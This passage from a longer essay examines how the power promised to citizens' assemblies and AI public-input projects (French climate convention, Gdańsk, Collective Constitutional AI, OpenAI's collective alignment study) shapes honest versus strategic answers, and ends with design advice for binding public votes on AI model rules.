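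Strong mandates are also rare. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation May Improve Decision-Making* notes that most deliberative projects have had no direct role in decisions. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*, cite evidence from nearly 200 projects and conclude that politicians have mostly picked the recommendations they liked.

Researchers could learn more by telling some groups that they will decide and others that they will only advise. A laboratory experiment in Nairobi with 570 people comes closest to this design. Groups performed a task to earn money for a shared fund, and each was randomly assigned one of three ways of getting its task: someone outside the group chose it, members voted by majority without discussion, or members talked until they agreed. Deliberation led to better collective decisions and made members more likely to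 agree with the result. But no group gave advice that someone else could overrule, so the experiment can't show whether people answer differently when they advise than when they decide.

The table lists the main cases, roughly from the weakest undertaking to the strongest.

| Case | What the organisers undertook | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas electricity polls, 1996–98 | To report customers' views to the state regulator | Companies invested more in renewable energy, and regulators became more committed to it |
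| Irish assemblies | To consider the recommendations, with a referendum on any change to the constitution | Three referendums, two of which agreed with the assembly |
| British Columbia, 2004 | To hold a referendum on any new voting system the assembly proposed | A majority voted for it, but too small a one |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | To pass on the proposals "without filter" | The government adopted some and weakened or dropped others |
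| Gdańsk, 2016–17 | To treat recommendations as binding | The city carried out about 75% |
| Zeguo, 2005 | To use the result to choose building projects | The township carried it out |

### Customers who knew the regulator was listening

In the 1990s, Texas required electricity companies to consult the public when planning future supplies. According to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), the state's regulator wanted them to ask scientific samples of people who had first been able to learn about the subject. Eight companies chose deliberative polls, which Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003) describe in *Listening to Customers*. Each company surveyed its customers by telephone, brought about 175 to 250 of them together for a town meeting, and surveyed them again. At most meetings, the state's utility commissioners sat on the panels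 that answered participants' questions. Participants knew that the people in charge wanted their opinions, though nobody had promised to follow those opinions.

The share of people willing to pay more each month for wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%, averaged over the eight polls, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Energy Choices* (2010). The median amount people offered for renewable energy ranged from $1 to $5 a month before the meetings, depending on the company, and from $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards.

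In most laboratory votes, people offered less when their answers had real consequences. Participants in these polls offered more after meeting the regulators, but they had also heard from experts and talked with other customers, so the rise may have had nothing to do with influence. Some of the changes look like learning. People who had first offered a lot tended to lower their figure, and those who had offered little or nothing tended to raise it. After the meeting, fewer people in many of the polls wanted renewable energy to be the company's first priority, and in all of the polls more people put saving energy first. Lehr and colleagues, who observed more than 100 of the small-group discussions, think participants had realised that renewables could not meet all the demand.

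More than a year after its poll, one company planned to add 25 to 50 cents to each customer's monthly bill to pay for a wind farm, and asked the poll's participants what they thought. They found the charge acceptable and said the company might do even more. This suggests their support had lasted, but the charge was far smaller than the amounts most of them had named. Lehr and colleagues treat those amounts as a ranking of the options rather than a forecast of what people would spend.

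In four of the polls, large shares of participants also wanted all customers to share the extra cost of renewable energy, rather than only those who volunteered to pay it. They are therefore less likely to have exaggerated their support in the hope that others would pay.

### Power with a fixed budget

Local party leaders in Zeguo, a Chinese township of about 120,000 people, had a list of thirty possible building projects and could afford only some of them, according to openDemocracy's *Chinese democracy*. In 2005 they held a one-day deliberative poll in which participants helped choose between the projects. *Public Consultation through Deliberation in China* describes it as the first deliberative poll, as far as its organisers knew, that a government had run itself and whose results it had then carried out as policy. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues,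 2010) presents it as a challenge to the common view that only established democracies can use such methods.

The projects competed for the same money, so participants had to choose among them, whatever they believed about their influence. This competition also gave them a reason to vote tactically, since someone who badly wanted a road could help it by underrating a popular park.

When Zeguo township held a similar exercise on its whole budget in 2008, 175 of the 197 people selected came, according to Study Times, a Chinese newspaper. The high turnout could mean that people make more effort when they have power over a decision, or that people in a one-party state find it hard to turn down an official invitation. The secret ballot made it safer to disagree with the officials, but the officials had drawn up the list.

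Voters in the Swiss canton of Glarus have even more power. They meet once a year in an assembly whose policy decisions are final (Gerber and Mueller 2018). But any voter can attend, so those who come may care more about the issues than those who stay at home. We therefore can't tell from Glarus how a random sample would use the same power.

### When the voters have the last word

An assembly can also decide what the public will vote on. In 2004 British Columbia's government asked 160 citizens to study the province's voting system, and promised a referendum on any new system they proposed. They proposed one by 146 votes to 7. The next year, 57.7% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% the government required.

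A referendum gives assembly members a reason to moderate their proposals. Suppose a member values a bold reform at 10, a modest one at 7, and no change at 0. If she thinks the bold reform has a 40% chance of passing and the modest one a 70% chance, the expected values are 4 and 4.9, so she should propose the modest reform even though she prefers the bold one. If other members reason the same way, the assembly will recommend less change than its members want.

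Ireland's assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion also led to referendums, because any change to the Irish constitution needs one. Giraudet and colleagues count three referendums after Irish assemblies, two of which matched the assembly's recommendation. A match doesn't prove that the members simply reported their own views. They may have held the same views as the public, guessed what it would accept, or persuaded it. In a field experiment in Korsholm, a Finnish municipality that held a referendum on a merger in 2019, reading a citizens' jury's statement increased voters' trust in the jury and their knowledge of the facts.

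### A promise of adoption "without filter"

The best evidence on what assembly members believe comes from France. In 2019, after months of protests that had begun partly over a carbon tax, President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its roughly 150 members, drawn by lot, had to find socially just ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. In return, he asked for proposals that the state could carry out as written, and lawyers helped the members draft them.

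The members only half believed Macron's promise. On the first day, the convention's facilitators asked how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, that the government would take their decisions into account. The average was 5.3. It rose to 5.7 by the end of the first weekend and to about 6.1 at the final voting session, after Macron had repeated the promise to them in person. Even this small rise may be misleading, because 155 people answered the first time and only 91 the last. These ratings aren't probabilities, but they are far from the certainty Macron had offered. An AI company that makes a similar promise can't assume participants will believe it.

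The members worked hard despite their doubts. Of the 178 people the organisers summoned, 104 attended every session, through a long transport strike and the start of the pandemic. They also asked for an extra weekend. The members received €84 a day, but few people would give up seven three-day weekends for that alone.

Some of the convention's decisions look cautious. Members rejected only one of 44 blocks of proposals, a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours, which many called "unrealistic". A lower speed limit on motorways passed with just 60% of the vote. Many opponents of these two ideas argued that adopting them would damage the convention's credibility with the public. The votes alone don't show whether members who rejected the shorter week honestly thought it unworkable or wanted it but voted strategically to protect the other proposals.

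The convention's treatment of the carbon tax is even harder to interpret. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion of it, saying that they weren't there to make up for the government's failures. One of them cited a question in the researchers' own survey as proof of a hidden plan to make the convention endorse the tax. Members with real power have more reason to suspect that they are being used. The group never discussed the tax again, and in the final session 57% of members who voted favoured a five-year pause before any debate on an increase. They may have changed their minds, feared that the tax would sink their other proposals, or refused to take the blame for an unpopular policy.

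The promise of adoption did not make the members cautious about everything. They went beyond their instructions by proposing changes to the constitution and a new crime of "ecocide", meaning serious harm to the environment.

### Bargains, blocks and wish lists

Apart from the working week and the speed limit, every block of proposals won between 85% and 100% of the vote. This broad agreement could be a sign of bargaining. The members had worked in five groups, on subjects such as housing and food, so each had helped to write only about a fifth of the proposals. A member of the food group could have supported the housing group's proposals in the hope that the housing group would support theirs.

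Giraudet and colleagues, who were part of a team of 30 researchers observing the convention, offer two other explanations. The first is that members trusted one another's work, rating their confidence in the other groups at 7.8 out of 10. The second is that they had to vote on whole blocks of up to 13 measures. Suppose a member values 12 measures in a block at +1 each and the thirteenth at −5. The block's total value to her is +7, so she votes yes, and her vote counts as support for a measure she dislikes. Many members complained about this rule, which they learned about only a few hours before voting.

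The convention also had no budget to keep within. Advisers estimated that its 149 proposals would cost about €6 billion a year, and gave members only rough estimates of how much each would reduce emissions. Of the members' 78 suggestions for raising money, 75 won a majority. Some of the most popular were taxes on wealth and higher rates for households with incomes above €250,000. Most members probably wouldn't have had to pay these taxes even if they became law, so a binding promise wouldn't have made their votes any less expressive.

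Assemblies without such a promise also produce long lists. At Poland's first national assembly, which a foundation organised to discuss energy poverty, 78 people produced 100 recommendations, according to Participedia. Zeguo's list was probably short more because of its budget than because of its mandate.

### Why the French members declined a referendum

The members could ask Macron to put their proposals to a national vote. They requested referendums on ecocide and the constitution, but between 60% and 80% voted against referendums on the technical measures. Several organisers had encouraged them to vote yes.

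Some members argued that the public had not studied the issues as they had. Others feared that people would use a referendum to vote for or against Macron. Both reasons are strategic, since these members were choosing the route that seemed most likely to get their proposals adopted. Many also dreaded campaigning, which they hadn't agreed to do when they joined. When researchers asked members at the start whom they would speak for, 36% said themselves and only 19% said the broader public.

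The members may have misjudged the public. In a survey of the general population, more than 65% supported every measure presented as a possible referendum question. But people might have answered differently after a campaign, or used a real vote to punish the president, as the members feared.

The route the members chose did little to protect their proposals. Macron rejected three, including the lower speed limit, and weakened others. The members had wanted to ban domestic flights where a train could make the journey in less than four hours, but he cut the threshold to two and a half. The government then rewrote many of the remaining proposals before sending them to parliament. LSE's *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* found that the authorities had implemented 20% of the recommendations, and described this as more impact than people generally assumed.

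### Polish thresholds

Gdańsk held Poland's first citizens' assemblies in 2016 and 2017. One of the organisers told Sitra, a Finnish public fund, that they had expected trouble persuading the mayor to make the recommendations binding, but he agreed at their first meeting. Earlier deliberative events in the Polish city of Poznań did not have binding results. newDemocracy's *Embedding Deliberative Democracy in Poland* calls Gdańsk's guarantee impressive because such promises are unusual.

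Polish mayors have combined this promise with a threshold, accepting any recommendation that wins a set share of the assembly's votes (80% in Gdańsk). On a single recommendation, a member still does best by voting honestly, because another yes can only help it pass. But a threshold gives members strong reasons to bargain before they vote. In an assembly of 60 with an 80% threshold, a recommendation needs 48 votes, so 13 opponents can block it, and its supporters may have to weaken it to win some of them over.

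Members can also trade votes. Suppose 42 of the 60 members want a car-free street and 42 want stricter rules on coal stoves. Six people who want only the street agree to vote for the stove rules, and six who want only the stove rules vote for the street in return. Both recommendations reach 48 votes and bind the mayor. Each would appear to have 80% support, though only 70% of members wanted it.

Vague recommendations can also help an assembly reach a high threshold, because people who disagree about a ban on coal may all vote to "improve air quality". *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens' Assemblies*, a study of the Gdańsk assemblies, found that about 75% of the recommendations became city policy. For almost a quarter, it was impossible to tell whether they had, mostly because they were so general. The threshold may have encouraged this, though assemblies without one can also make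 vague recommendations.

At least 11% of the recommendations became policy for other reasons, such as a national law or pressure from interest groups, so at most about 64% became policy because of the assemblies. The city had planned or carried out some of the measures before the assemblies met. One person involved called the process "a little bit manipulative" because it gave public approval to decisions officials had already made. Nobody monitored whether the city kept its promise.

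A mayor can easily make a binding promise on topics where he expects to like the answer. An AI company could similarly let the public decide only matters on which it had no strong view. Participants who noticed this might put little effort into their answers, even if the company always kept its word.

### Secret ballots and agreed statements

Most assemblies end with a vote, but some ask members to write a statement together. In 2006 researchers in Finland held a one-off deliberation in which 135 people discussed whether to build the country's sixth nuclear power plant. They randomly assigned half of the small groups to decide by secret ballot and half to write a common statement. Grönlund, Setälä and Herne expected writing a statement to lead to deeper deliberation. It also puts more pressure on a lone dissenter, who has to argue with the rest of the group to change the text instead of voting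 no in private. The experiment varied only how the groups reached their conclusions. In both cases, the decision about the plant belonged to Finland's government and parliament.

*Deliberation in group decisions* reports an experiment in which groups played a version of the dictator game for real money. Some groups had to agree unanimously on how much to share, while others adopted the median of their members' answers. Discussion made people's choices more moderate under both rules. The effect was strongest for selfish people in mixed groups, but even entirely selfish groups made less extreme choices than their members had alone. This contrasts with Tinghög's finding that people are less generous when they vote in a group, perhaps because the groups in this experiment talked first. People may therefore moderate their positions for non-strategic reasons, such as having listened to others or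 not wanting to look greedy.

Secrecy may also change how much a binding promise matters. If Bénabou and colleagues are right about image, members of an advisory group that writes a joint statement may care mainly about looking good, while a binding mandate would also give them a reason to weigh the consequences. Image matters less with a secret ballot, though people may still vote to feel good about themselves. This is a prediction, since neither experiment compared advisory groups with binding ones.

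The French convention used both methods. Its facilitators preferred seeking consensus in the small groups to holding interim votes. On rare occasions they asked for a show of hands, which Giraudet and colleagues criticise as a threat to sincere voting.

### Who comes, and who tries to influence them

Supporters of strong mandates argue that people will give more time to a decision that counts, and that the promise of a strong mandate will attract those who usually expect politicians to ignore them. The French members' answers partly support this. When the facilitators asked members for their two main reasons for coming, 43% chose having an effect on how the state managed the ecological transition, while 13% chose curiosity about the process.

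Two French exercises from 2019 also seem to support the argument, although recruiters for one of them, the climate convention, set quotas for education that could explain the whole difference. Early that year the government held 18 regional conferences of randomly selected citizens, which lasted a day and a half, without promising to adopt their proposals unfiltered. About 64% of the participants had a qualification above the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam, compared with 28% at the climate convention and 26% in the whole population.

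Even with the promise, the convention was an imperfect sample of the public. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021) found in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* that 64% of the people who responded to the recruiters were ineligible or declined to take part. About 48% of the members thought that most people can be trusted, compared with 33% of the public. The members also cared somewhat more about the environment. People who distrust politicians may not believe a promise of power enough to give up a weekend to take part.

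Real power also gives outsiders a reason to lobby. Several organisations published appeals to the French members, who sometimes mentioned these appeals in their discussions. Some of the convention's experts pushed for measures they liked or dismissed others. The organisers eventually made the groups' drafting sessions confidential to protect them from outside influence. Yet the members largely ignored about 3,400 suggestions from the public and turned down the referendum that leading organisers wanted. Lobbying clearly didn't control the members' decisions, but it is unknown how much it shaped the details.

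In Texas, the companies brought the lobbyists into the process. Committees of company representatives and interest groups approved the questions and briefing materials, and many of their members argued their case openly as panellists. The results followed the same general pattern even when the speakers changed, which makes it somewhat less likely that a few charismatic experts swayed everyone. But the same kinds of interests took part each time.

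### After a broken promise

In February 2021, the French members met again and rated the government's response to their work at 3.3 out of 10 on average. About 20 people gave zeros on many measures, including ones that the convention's advisers thought the government had followed up well. Giraudet and colleagues suspect that these members were voting strategically to show strong disapproval. Without 20 zeros among the 96 ratings, the average would have been about 4.2, which is still low. The ratings were not binding, so the zeros may also have been expressive. Either way, people who had spent months weighing detailed proposals could still exaggerate when their only remaining input was a score.

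Their anger didn't extend to assemblies in general. At the same meeting, members gave an average of 7.6 out of 10 when asked how far citizens' assemblies could improve democracy in France. Some members founded an association to monitor what happened to their proposals, and at least six joined leading political parties and ran for office. The most disillusioned members may not have come back to vote, so the meeting's results probably understate the damage.

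The public was less forgiving. Fabre and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people shortly before the convention published its proposals and another 1,000 a few months later. Across both surveys, 58% of those who had heard of the convention agreed with more negative descriptions of it than positive ones. Criticism grew between the surveys, as it became clear that Macron would not keep his promise. But many more people had heard of the convention by then, so the broken promise may not explain all of the increase.

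To isolate this effect, researchers have to vary what happens to the recommendations. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, point out that earlier studies of whether assemblies make decisions seem more legitimate had not considered the harm of ignoring an assembly's advice. Their survey experiment in Ireland compares people's reactions when politicians honour that advice and when they don't. This kind of experiment measures how onlookers judge a decision, so it can't show whether participants who have seen their own work ignored will answer the next consultation less carefully or refuse to answer it.

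## What public input projects for AI models told participants and did with the answers

AI companies have promised participants much less than President Macron promised the French climate convention. Since 2023, three projects have each asked roughly 1,000 people what would make AI safe or how a chatbot should behave. No company involved committed to adopting the results.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, ran the earliest of the three projects, which it describes in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). In June 2023, it asked 1,000 Americans which safety concerns mattered most to them. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending a roundtable with some participants, considering the findings and responding to them.

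The same non-profit worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI, in which people voted on rules for a chatbot and added their own. In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment study, people in 19 countries ranked chatbot replies and rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to +10. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published those ratings as a dataset.

| Project | What organisers told participants about influence | Task | Use of the answers |
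|---|---|---|---|
| Safety priorities, 2023 | The process would inform decisions at leading AI labs | Choose between two statements; add more | A report, to which OpenAI replied |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The process would produce rules to train a chatbot | Agree, disagree or pass; add more | Rules for a research model |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | Unknown | Rank four replies | Some changes to the Model Spec |
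| CoVal ratings, from the same study | Unknown | Rate criteria; add more | A public dataset for comparing models |

None of the organisers reports asking participants how much influence they expected to have.

### What people heard about their influence

The Collective Intelligence Project told the people it recruited in June 2023 that they would inform decision-making at "leading AI labs", but only OpenAI had agreed to respond. A careful participant would have understood that she was giving advice, but not which decisions it might affect or when.

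The organisers wanted to know which risks researchers should design tests for, but their question to participants was broader. The organisers wrote 92 opening statements with such tests in mind, including one that a language model should not pretend to be human. Participants saw only the start of a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They added 44 statements that passed moderation, including the five that ranked highest. Several of the most popular statements concerned regulation and public understanding, which no test of a model can settle. Participants had answered the broader question, and the organisers widened their recommendations to reflect those answers.

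According to Huang and colleagues, Collective Constitutional AI told participants that the process would produce rules to train an AI chatbot, and that the researchers wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. Both statements were true, but Anthropic used the rules to train a separate model and kept its own constitution for Claude, the product people used. Participants who thought they were shaping a commercial chatbot would have overestimated their influence.

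One of the six people at the OpenAI roundtable had mistakenly thought he could teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it, and was surprised to learn that chatbots generally don't learn directly from conversations. Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to repeat racist messages in 2016, worked more like the one he imagined. Its users didn't need to be promised influence because they could see the results themselves.

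Tay's users were self-selected, and a small hostile group was enough to do the damage, so the case doesn't show that most people abuse visible influence. The later projects recruited their participants and moderated what they wrote, and any change to a model came only after months of further work. That delay makes sabotage less rewarding, but it may also give honest participants less reason to take care.

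### Votes that cost nothing

The 2023 exercise on safety priorities showed people two statements at a time and asked them to choose one. This had an advantage over a list of Agree buttons, because nobody could approve of everything. But the software ranked statements by their wins and losses, much like a Borda count, so a person could help her favourite by voting against its strongest rivals, even when they were paired with statements she thought trivial. To do this well, she would have had to know which rivals were strongest. The 136 statements formed 9,180 possible pairs, and she could not choose which ones she saw.

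A more likely problem is that broad statements rank above narrow ones. The wish that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people" came fourth. Almost nobody opposes that, and it covers many of the specific harms elsewhere on the list. The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people were more concerned about good governance than about any specific risk. That may be true, but it is also easy to ask for "sufficient regulations" when the question doesn't mention the downsides regulation might have, such as a slower or more expensive chatbot. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how much people would give up for their top priorities.

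Collective Constitutional AI let people approve as many rules as they liked. As far as they knew, voting for one rule never made another less likely to be adopted, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between rules. The votes showed wide agreement. Huang and colleagues measured division as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with a statement. The median score was 0.25, which a statement would get if 85% agreed, 10% disagreed and 5% passed. The researchers suggest that public participation in AI could therefore bridge partisan divides.

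Some of this agreement may have been careless. Suppose that in each of the two opinion groups, one person in five agrees with every statement, and 80% of the others agree with a particular rule. Support in each group rises from 80% to 84%, and the consensus score, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the two groups' shares, rises from 0.64 to 0.71. The real share of people who agreed with everything was probably not much above one in five, at least if it was similar in both groups, because the least popular statement scored 0.04 (20% times 20%) and a larger share would have raised that score.

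Careless approval would also have raised the scores of nearly all the rules. That could have made the public look more united than it was without greatly changing which rules reached the final list. The researchers published the anonymised votes, so anyone can check how many people agreed with everything.

### Rankings for a rule nobody saw

Participants in OpenAI's 2025 study knew much less about what they were influencing. They ranked four replies to each of up to 20 prompts, without having to read the Model Spec. OpenAI then used a reasoning model to estimate how the Spec required the same replies to be ranked, and looked for possible changes to the Spec where the two rankings differed most.

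This would have given people a reason to exaggerate their disagreements if they had known about it. Suppose the Spec favours a refusal, and a participant thinks the refusal is the second-best of the four replies. Ranking it second contradicts the Spec on one of the three comparisons that involve the refusal, while ranking it last contradicts the Spec on all three and makes the rule look less popular. To do this deliberately, she would have to guess which reply the Spec favoured and that OpenAI was looking for disagreement. Without that knowledge, she had little reason to rank the replies dishonestly.

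On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the Spec's text. Careless participants, on the other hand, would have lowered the average. If agreement means choosing the same reply as the better of two, someone who ranks at random should match the model half the time. If 20% of participants ranked at random, the rest would have to agree with the model 87.5% of the time to produce an average of 80%.

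Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Many people want to seem tolerant, respectable or loyal to their side on these topics, so expressive answers may have been most common where OpenAI was looking for changes to make.

### Ratings from −10 to +10

The ratings of criteria left the most room for exaggeration. For each prompt, participants saw six criteria, such as giving both sides of an argument. They gave a criterion a positive rating if they wanted the model to meet it and a negative rating if they wanted the model to avoid it, and chose a number further from zero the more they cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

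Hitzig and colleagues used the ratings to score chatbot replies. For each criterion a reply met, they multiplied the criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They then added up the results and divided the total by the highest possible score. The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated.

Suppose 16 people rate a shared criterion and give it an average of +5. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points before the final division. If one person writes her own criterion and rates it +10, it is also worth 10 points, so she has as much influence over the score as all 16 people have through the shared criterion.

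Exaggerating has a much larger effect on a participant's own criterion than on a shared one. If her true rating of a shared criterion is +4 but she reports +10, the average of 16 ratings rises by 0.375 and the criterion gains 0.75 points. The same exaggeration adds 6 points to her own criterion, eight times as much. Using the median would limit her effect on the shared criterion, but not on a criterion with only one rater.

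A participant can exaggerate without knowing how ratings are counted, since she can guess that a bigger number will count for more. She also gives up nothing by exaggerating, because she can rate one criterion +10 and still rate the others +10. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the average rating was positive both for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and for including relevant Islamic context. Different people may have supported each criterion, but the format also allowed one person to give high ratings to conflicting criteria.

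The researchers also made a shorter version of the dataset, with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. They merged similar criteria and aimed to keep those with the highest average ratings. A criterion rated by only one person could rank highly under this rule if that person rated it highly, though the researchers reviewed the results and say the short version favours the dominant views among participants.

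In a follow-up study with 982 people, some of them new, participants preferred the reply with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the ratings contain real information. This result shows that the ratings are useful but doesn't test whether they are honest, because someone who reports +10 instead of +4 still gets the direction right. The researchers also had to delete written criteria such as "Yes" and "I like this", so some participants clearly put in little effort.

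### What the companies did next

OpenAI did the little it had agreed to do in 2023. In its published reply, it accepted that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation. It also listed work already under way, including early efforts on AI literacy and grants to ten teams developing methods of public input. It set no dates and did not discuss the recommendation that companies show they are enforcing their usage policies. The six people at the roundtable could raise their concerns with the company directly, but the organisers had chosen them from the first few volunteers who replied.

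The organisers removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, so OpenAI received no votes on them. A person who held that view could still choose between other safety concerns, but her votes would show which precautions she preferred without showing that she wanted work on AI to stop.

In OpenAI's 2025 study, an answer's chance of influencing the Model Spec depended on the prompt. The Model Spec puts some rules above others, and OpenAI was less likely to accept changes to those near the top. Participants could not tell from a prompt whether it concerned a default that staff would readily adjust or a rule that staff had almost no intention of changing.

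The proposals could also go beyond what anyone had asked the participants. From one conversation, a researcher inferred that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. The inference seems sensible, but OpenAI didn't ask the participants about its final proposals, so they couldn't confirm it. They would also struggle to trace their influence now, because OpenAI added and retired sections when it reorganised the Spec in October 2026.

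The ratings had a less direct use. Hitzig and colleagues released them as a tool for studying disagreement and comparing models, and warned that a higher score is not always better. A participant who gave extreme ratings hoping to change ChatGPT was therefore contributing mainly to research. Because the data are public, she may also have unknowingly helped shape other companies' models.

In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who helps design citizens' assemblies, criticizes Anthropic for not making public votes a regular part of writing its rules. She writes that a small internal team wrote Claude's January 2026 constitution with advice from outside experts and the model itself, but not from the millions of people who use it.

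### The comparison nobody has made

None of these projects randomised what participants were told about their influence. The two 2023 exercises come closest to allowing a comparison. Each involved about 1,000 Americans, and the organisers told one group that they would inform decisions and the other that they would produce rules for training. But the groups answered different questions in different formats, and only Collective Constitutional AI is known to have screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, so any difference in the answers could have come from these differences in design.

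The results are also hard to interpret without a measure of whether participants believed their input was binding. The broad agreement in Collective Constitutional AI could mean that people took the prospect of training a chatbot seriously and wanted similar things, or that they expected little to come of the exercise and approved of whatever sounded nice.

### From a thousand people to a billion

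Organizers of larger consultations have not promised participants more. In 2025, according to Landemore, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. Participants didn't vote on any rules, so it is hard to see what a strategic participant would have tried to change.

Meta's Community Forums were smaller but let people talk to one another. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in 2022, and more than 1,000 people discussed generative AI in each of two further forums, in 2023 and 2024. Landemore calls them pilots that measured sentiment and wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the first forum. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, points to reports about Meta's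 internal AI guidelines as a sign that small groups still write such rules behind closed doors. People who notice this may expect less from the next forum.

Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation in three stages. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do and never do, and language models would draft a global constitution from the replies within months. People would then test and revise the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global assembly with the power to ratify, change or replace the draft.

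She expects the constitution to bind governments and companies through reputation rather than courts, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, and admits that many signatories violate that declaration daily. To believe that their answers mattered, participants would have to believe that the answers would affect the draft and that powerful institutions would feel obliged to follow it.

The first of these beliefs would be especially hard to hold in the opening stage, because one reply among hundreds of millions has almost no influence and a participant can't see how a language model will summarise it. She might reasonably use the conversation to express a hope or a grievance. An organised campaign would have more reason to answer strategically, because the model could summarise thousands of similar replies as a common concern.

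Landemore herself also raises the objections that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers have values of their own. She cites an Economist investigation that found many of 25 leading models expressed more extreme views than the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. A participant from a religious country might therefore overstate her view because she suspects the model will tone it down. Landemore proposes drafting the text with several models, publishing regional differences and correcting the result in the later stages.

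The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give community assemblies a place in international AI governance. It held events in Geneva in July 2026, sent recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI, and began designing a toolkit for local assemblies in September. A summary from the Social Science Research Council quotes the campaign as asking leaders for "docking points", where they would hear, consider and engage with the conclusions of assemblies around the world. The assemblies' role would therefore be advisory. Unless leaders also promise to reply to each recommendation, assembly members will find it hard to know whether anyone used their work.

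An older idea would have given the public much more power. In an essay from Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggest that a citizens' assembly with members from all over the world could supplement or replace OpenAI's appointed board. Because the members would share or hold the board's authority over the company, they would have far more reason than survey respondents to think about the consequences of their votes. They would also be an obvious target for lobbying.

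### An assembly on the pace of AI

In 2023, the organisers couldn't act on the wish to stop AI. By September 2026, the heads of the largest companies were discussing a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one on September 12, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. Eleven days later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposed a citizens' assembly on the question, independent of the companies and national governments. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, co-wrote the piece.

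Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 4 whatever its rivals do, and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down if it thinks its rivals are more than 40% likely to do the same. An assembly that could not give orders might still change the company's decision by raising that estimate from 30% to 50%.

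Amodei and Altman have also promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Landemore and Tang think this won't reassure rivals enough if the companies hire the evaluators and set the limits they check. They argue that a slowdown also needs a witness whom all sides find credible.

The argument depends on what a company could gain by racing while the others hold back. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 4, the company would race even if it were certain its rivals would slow down, so assurances about them would not help. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. An assembly would be most useful if companies and governments already accepted this danger and doubted only one another.

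Assembly members' influence would depend on how companies and governments expected each other to react, so even an honest organiser could not tell them how likely their decision was to take effect. Some members would also have more to lose than others. A member from a country with no leading AI company might give up little by voting for a slowdown, while one who hoped AI would soon cure her illness could lose a great deal.

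Polls are a poor guide to what such an assembly would decide. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The respondents had no reason to think their answers would bring about a pause, or to work out what they would lose from one. With real power, they might become more cautious about either stopping AI or letting it continue.

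Timing is another difficulty, because an assembly takes months and a dangerous new model could appear much sooner. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Officials would still make the urgent decisions. But members would be setting limits for an emergency that might never happen, so they could treat even a binding decision as partly hypothetical.

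## How to design a process for honest input

Most public input projects for AI models have left participants to guess what effect their answers would have. A company that wants honest answers can avoid this by choosing, before it writes any questions, which decisions to hand over to participants.

### What to bind and how to announce it

The company should bind itself only on questions where it could accept every option on the ballot. If participants suspect that staff will overrule an unwelcome result, they have less reason to answer carefully, as the votes on the recycling container suggested.

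Some limits should stay outside the vote, such as legal duties and rules against helping people build weapons. The company should publish them in advance, because adding a veto afterwards turns a binding vote into an advisory one. Its promise should cover the text of its specification and include published tests of whether the model follows that text. The company may then have to adopt a rule its staff consider a mistake. It can limit the damage by letting each rule expire after a year unless people vote for it again. A repeat vote on the same rule gives nobody a reason to lie.

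Participants also need to know how much power they have. A few sentences on the voting screen can cover which document the vote will change, how much support a rule needs, what the company can still veto and when it will decide. Small print is not enough because many people skip it, as most participants did in one of the St. Louis experiments.

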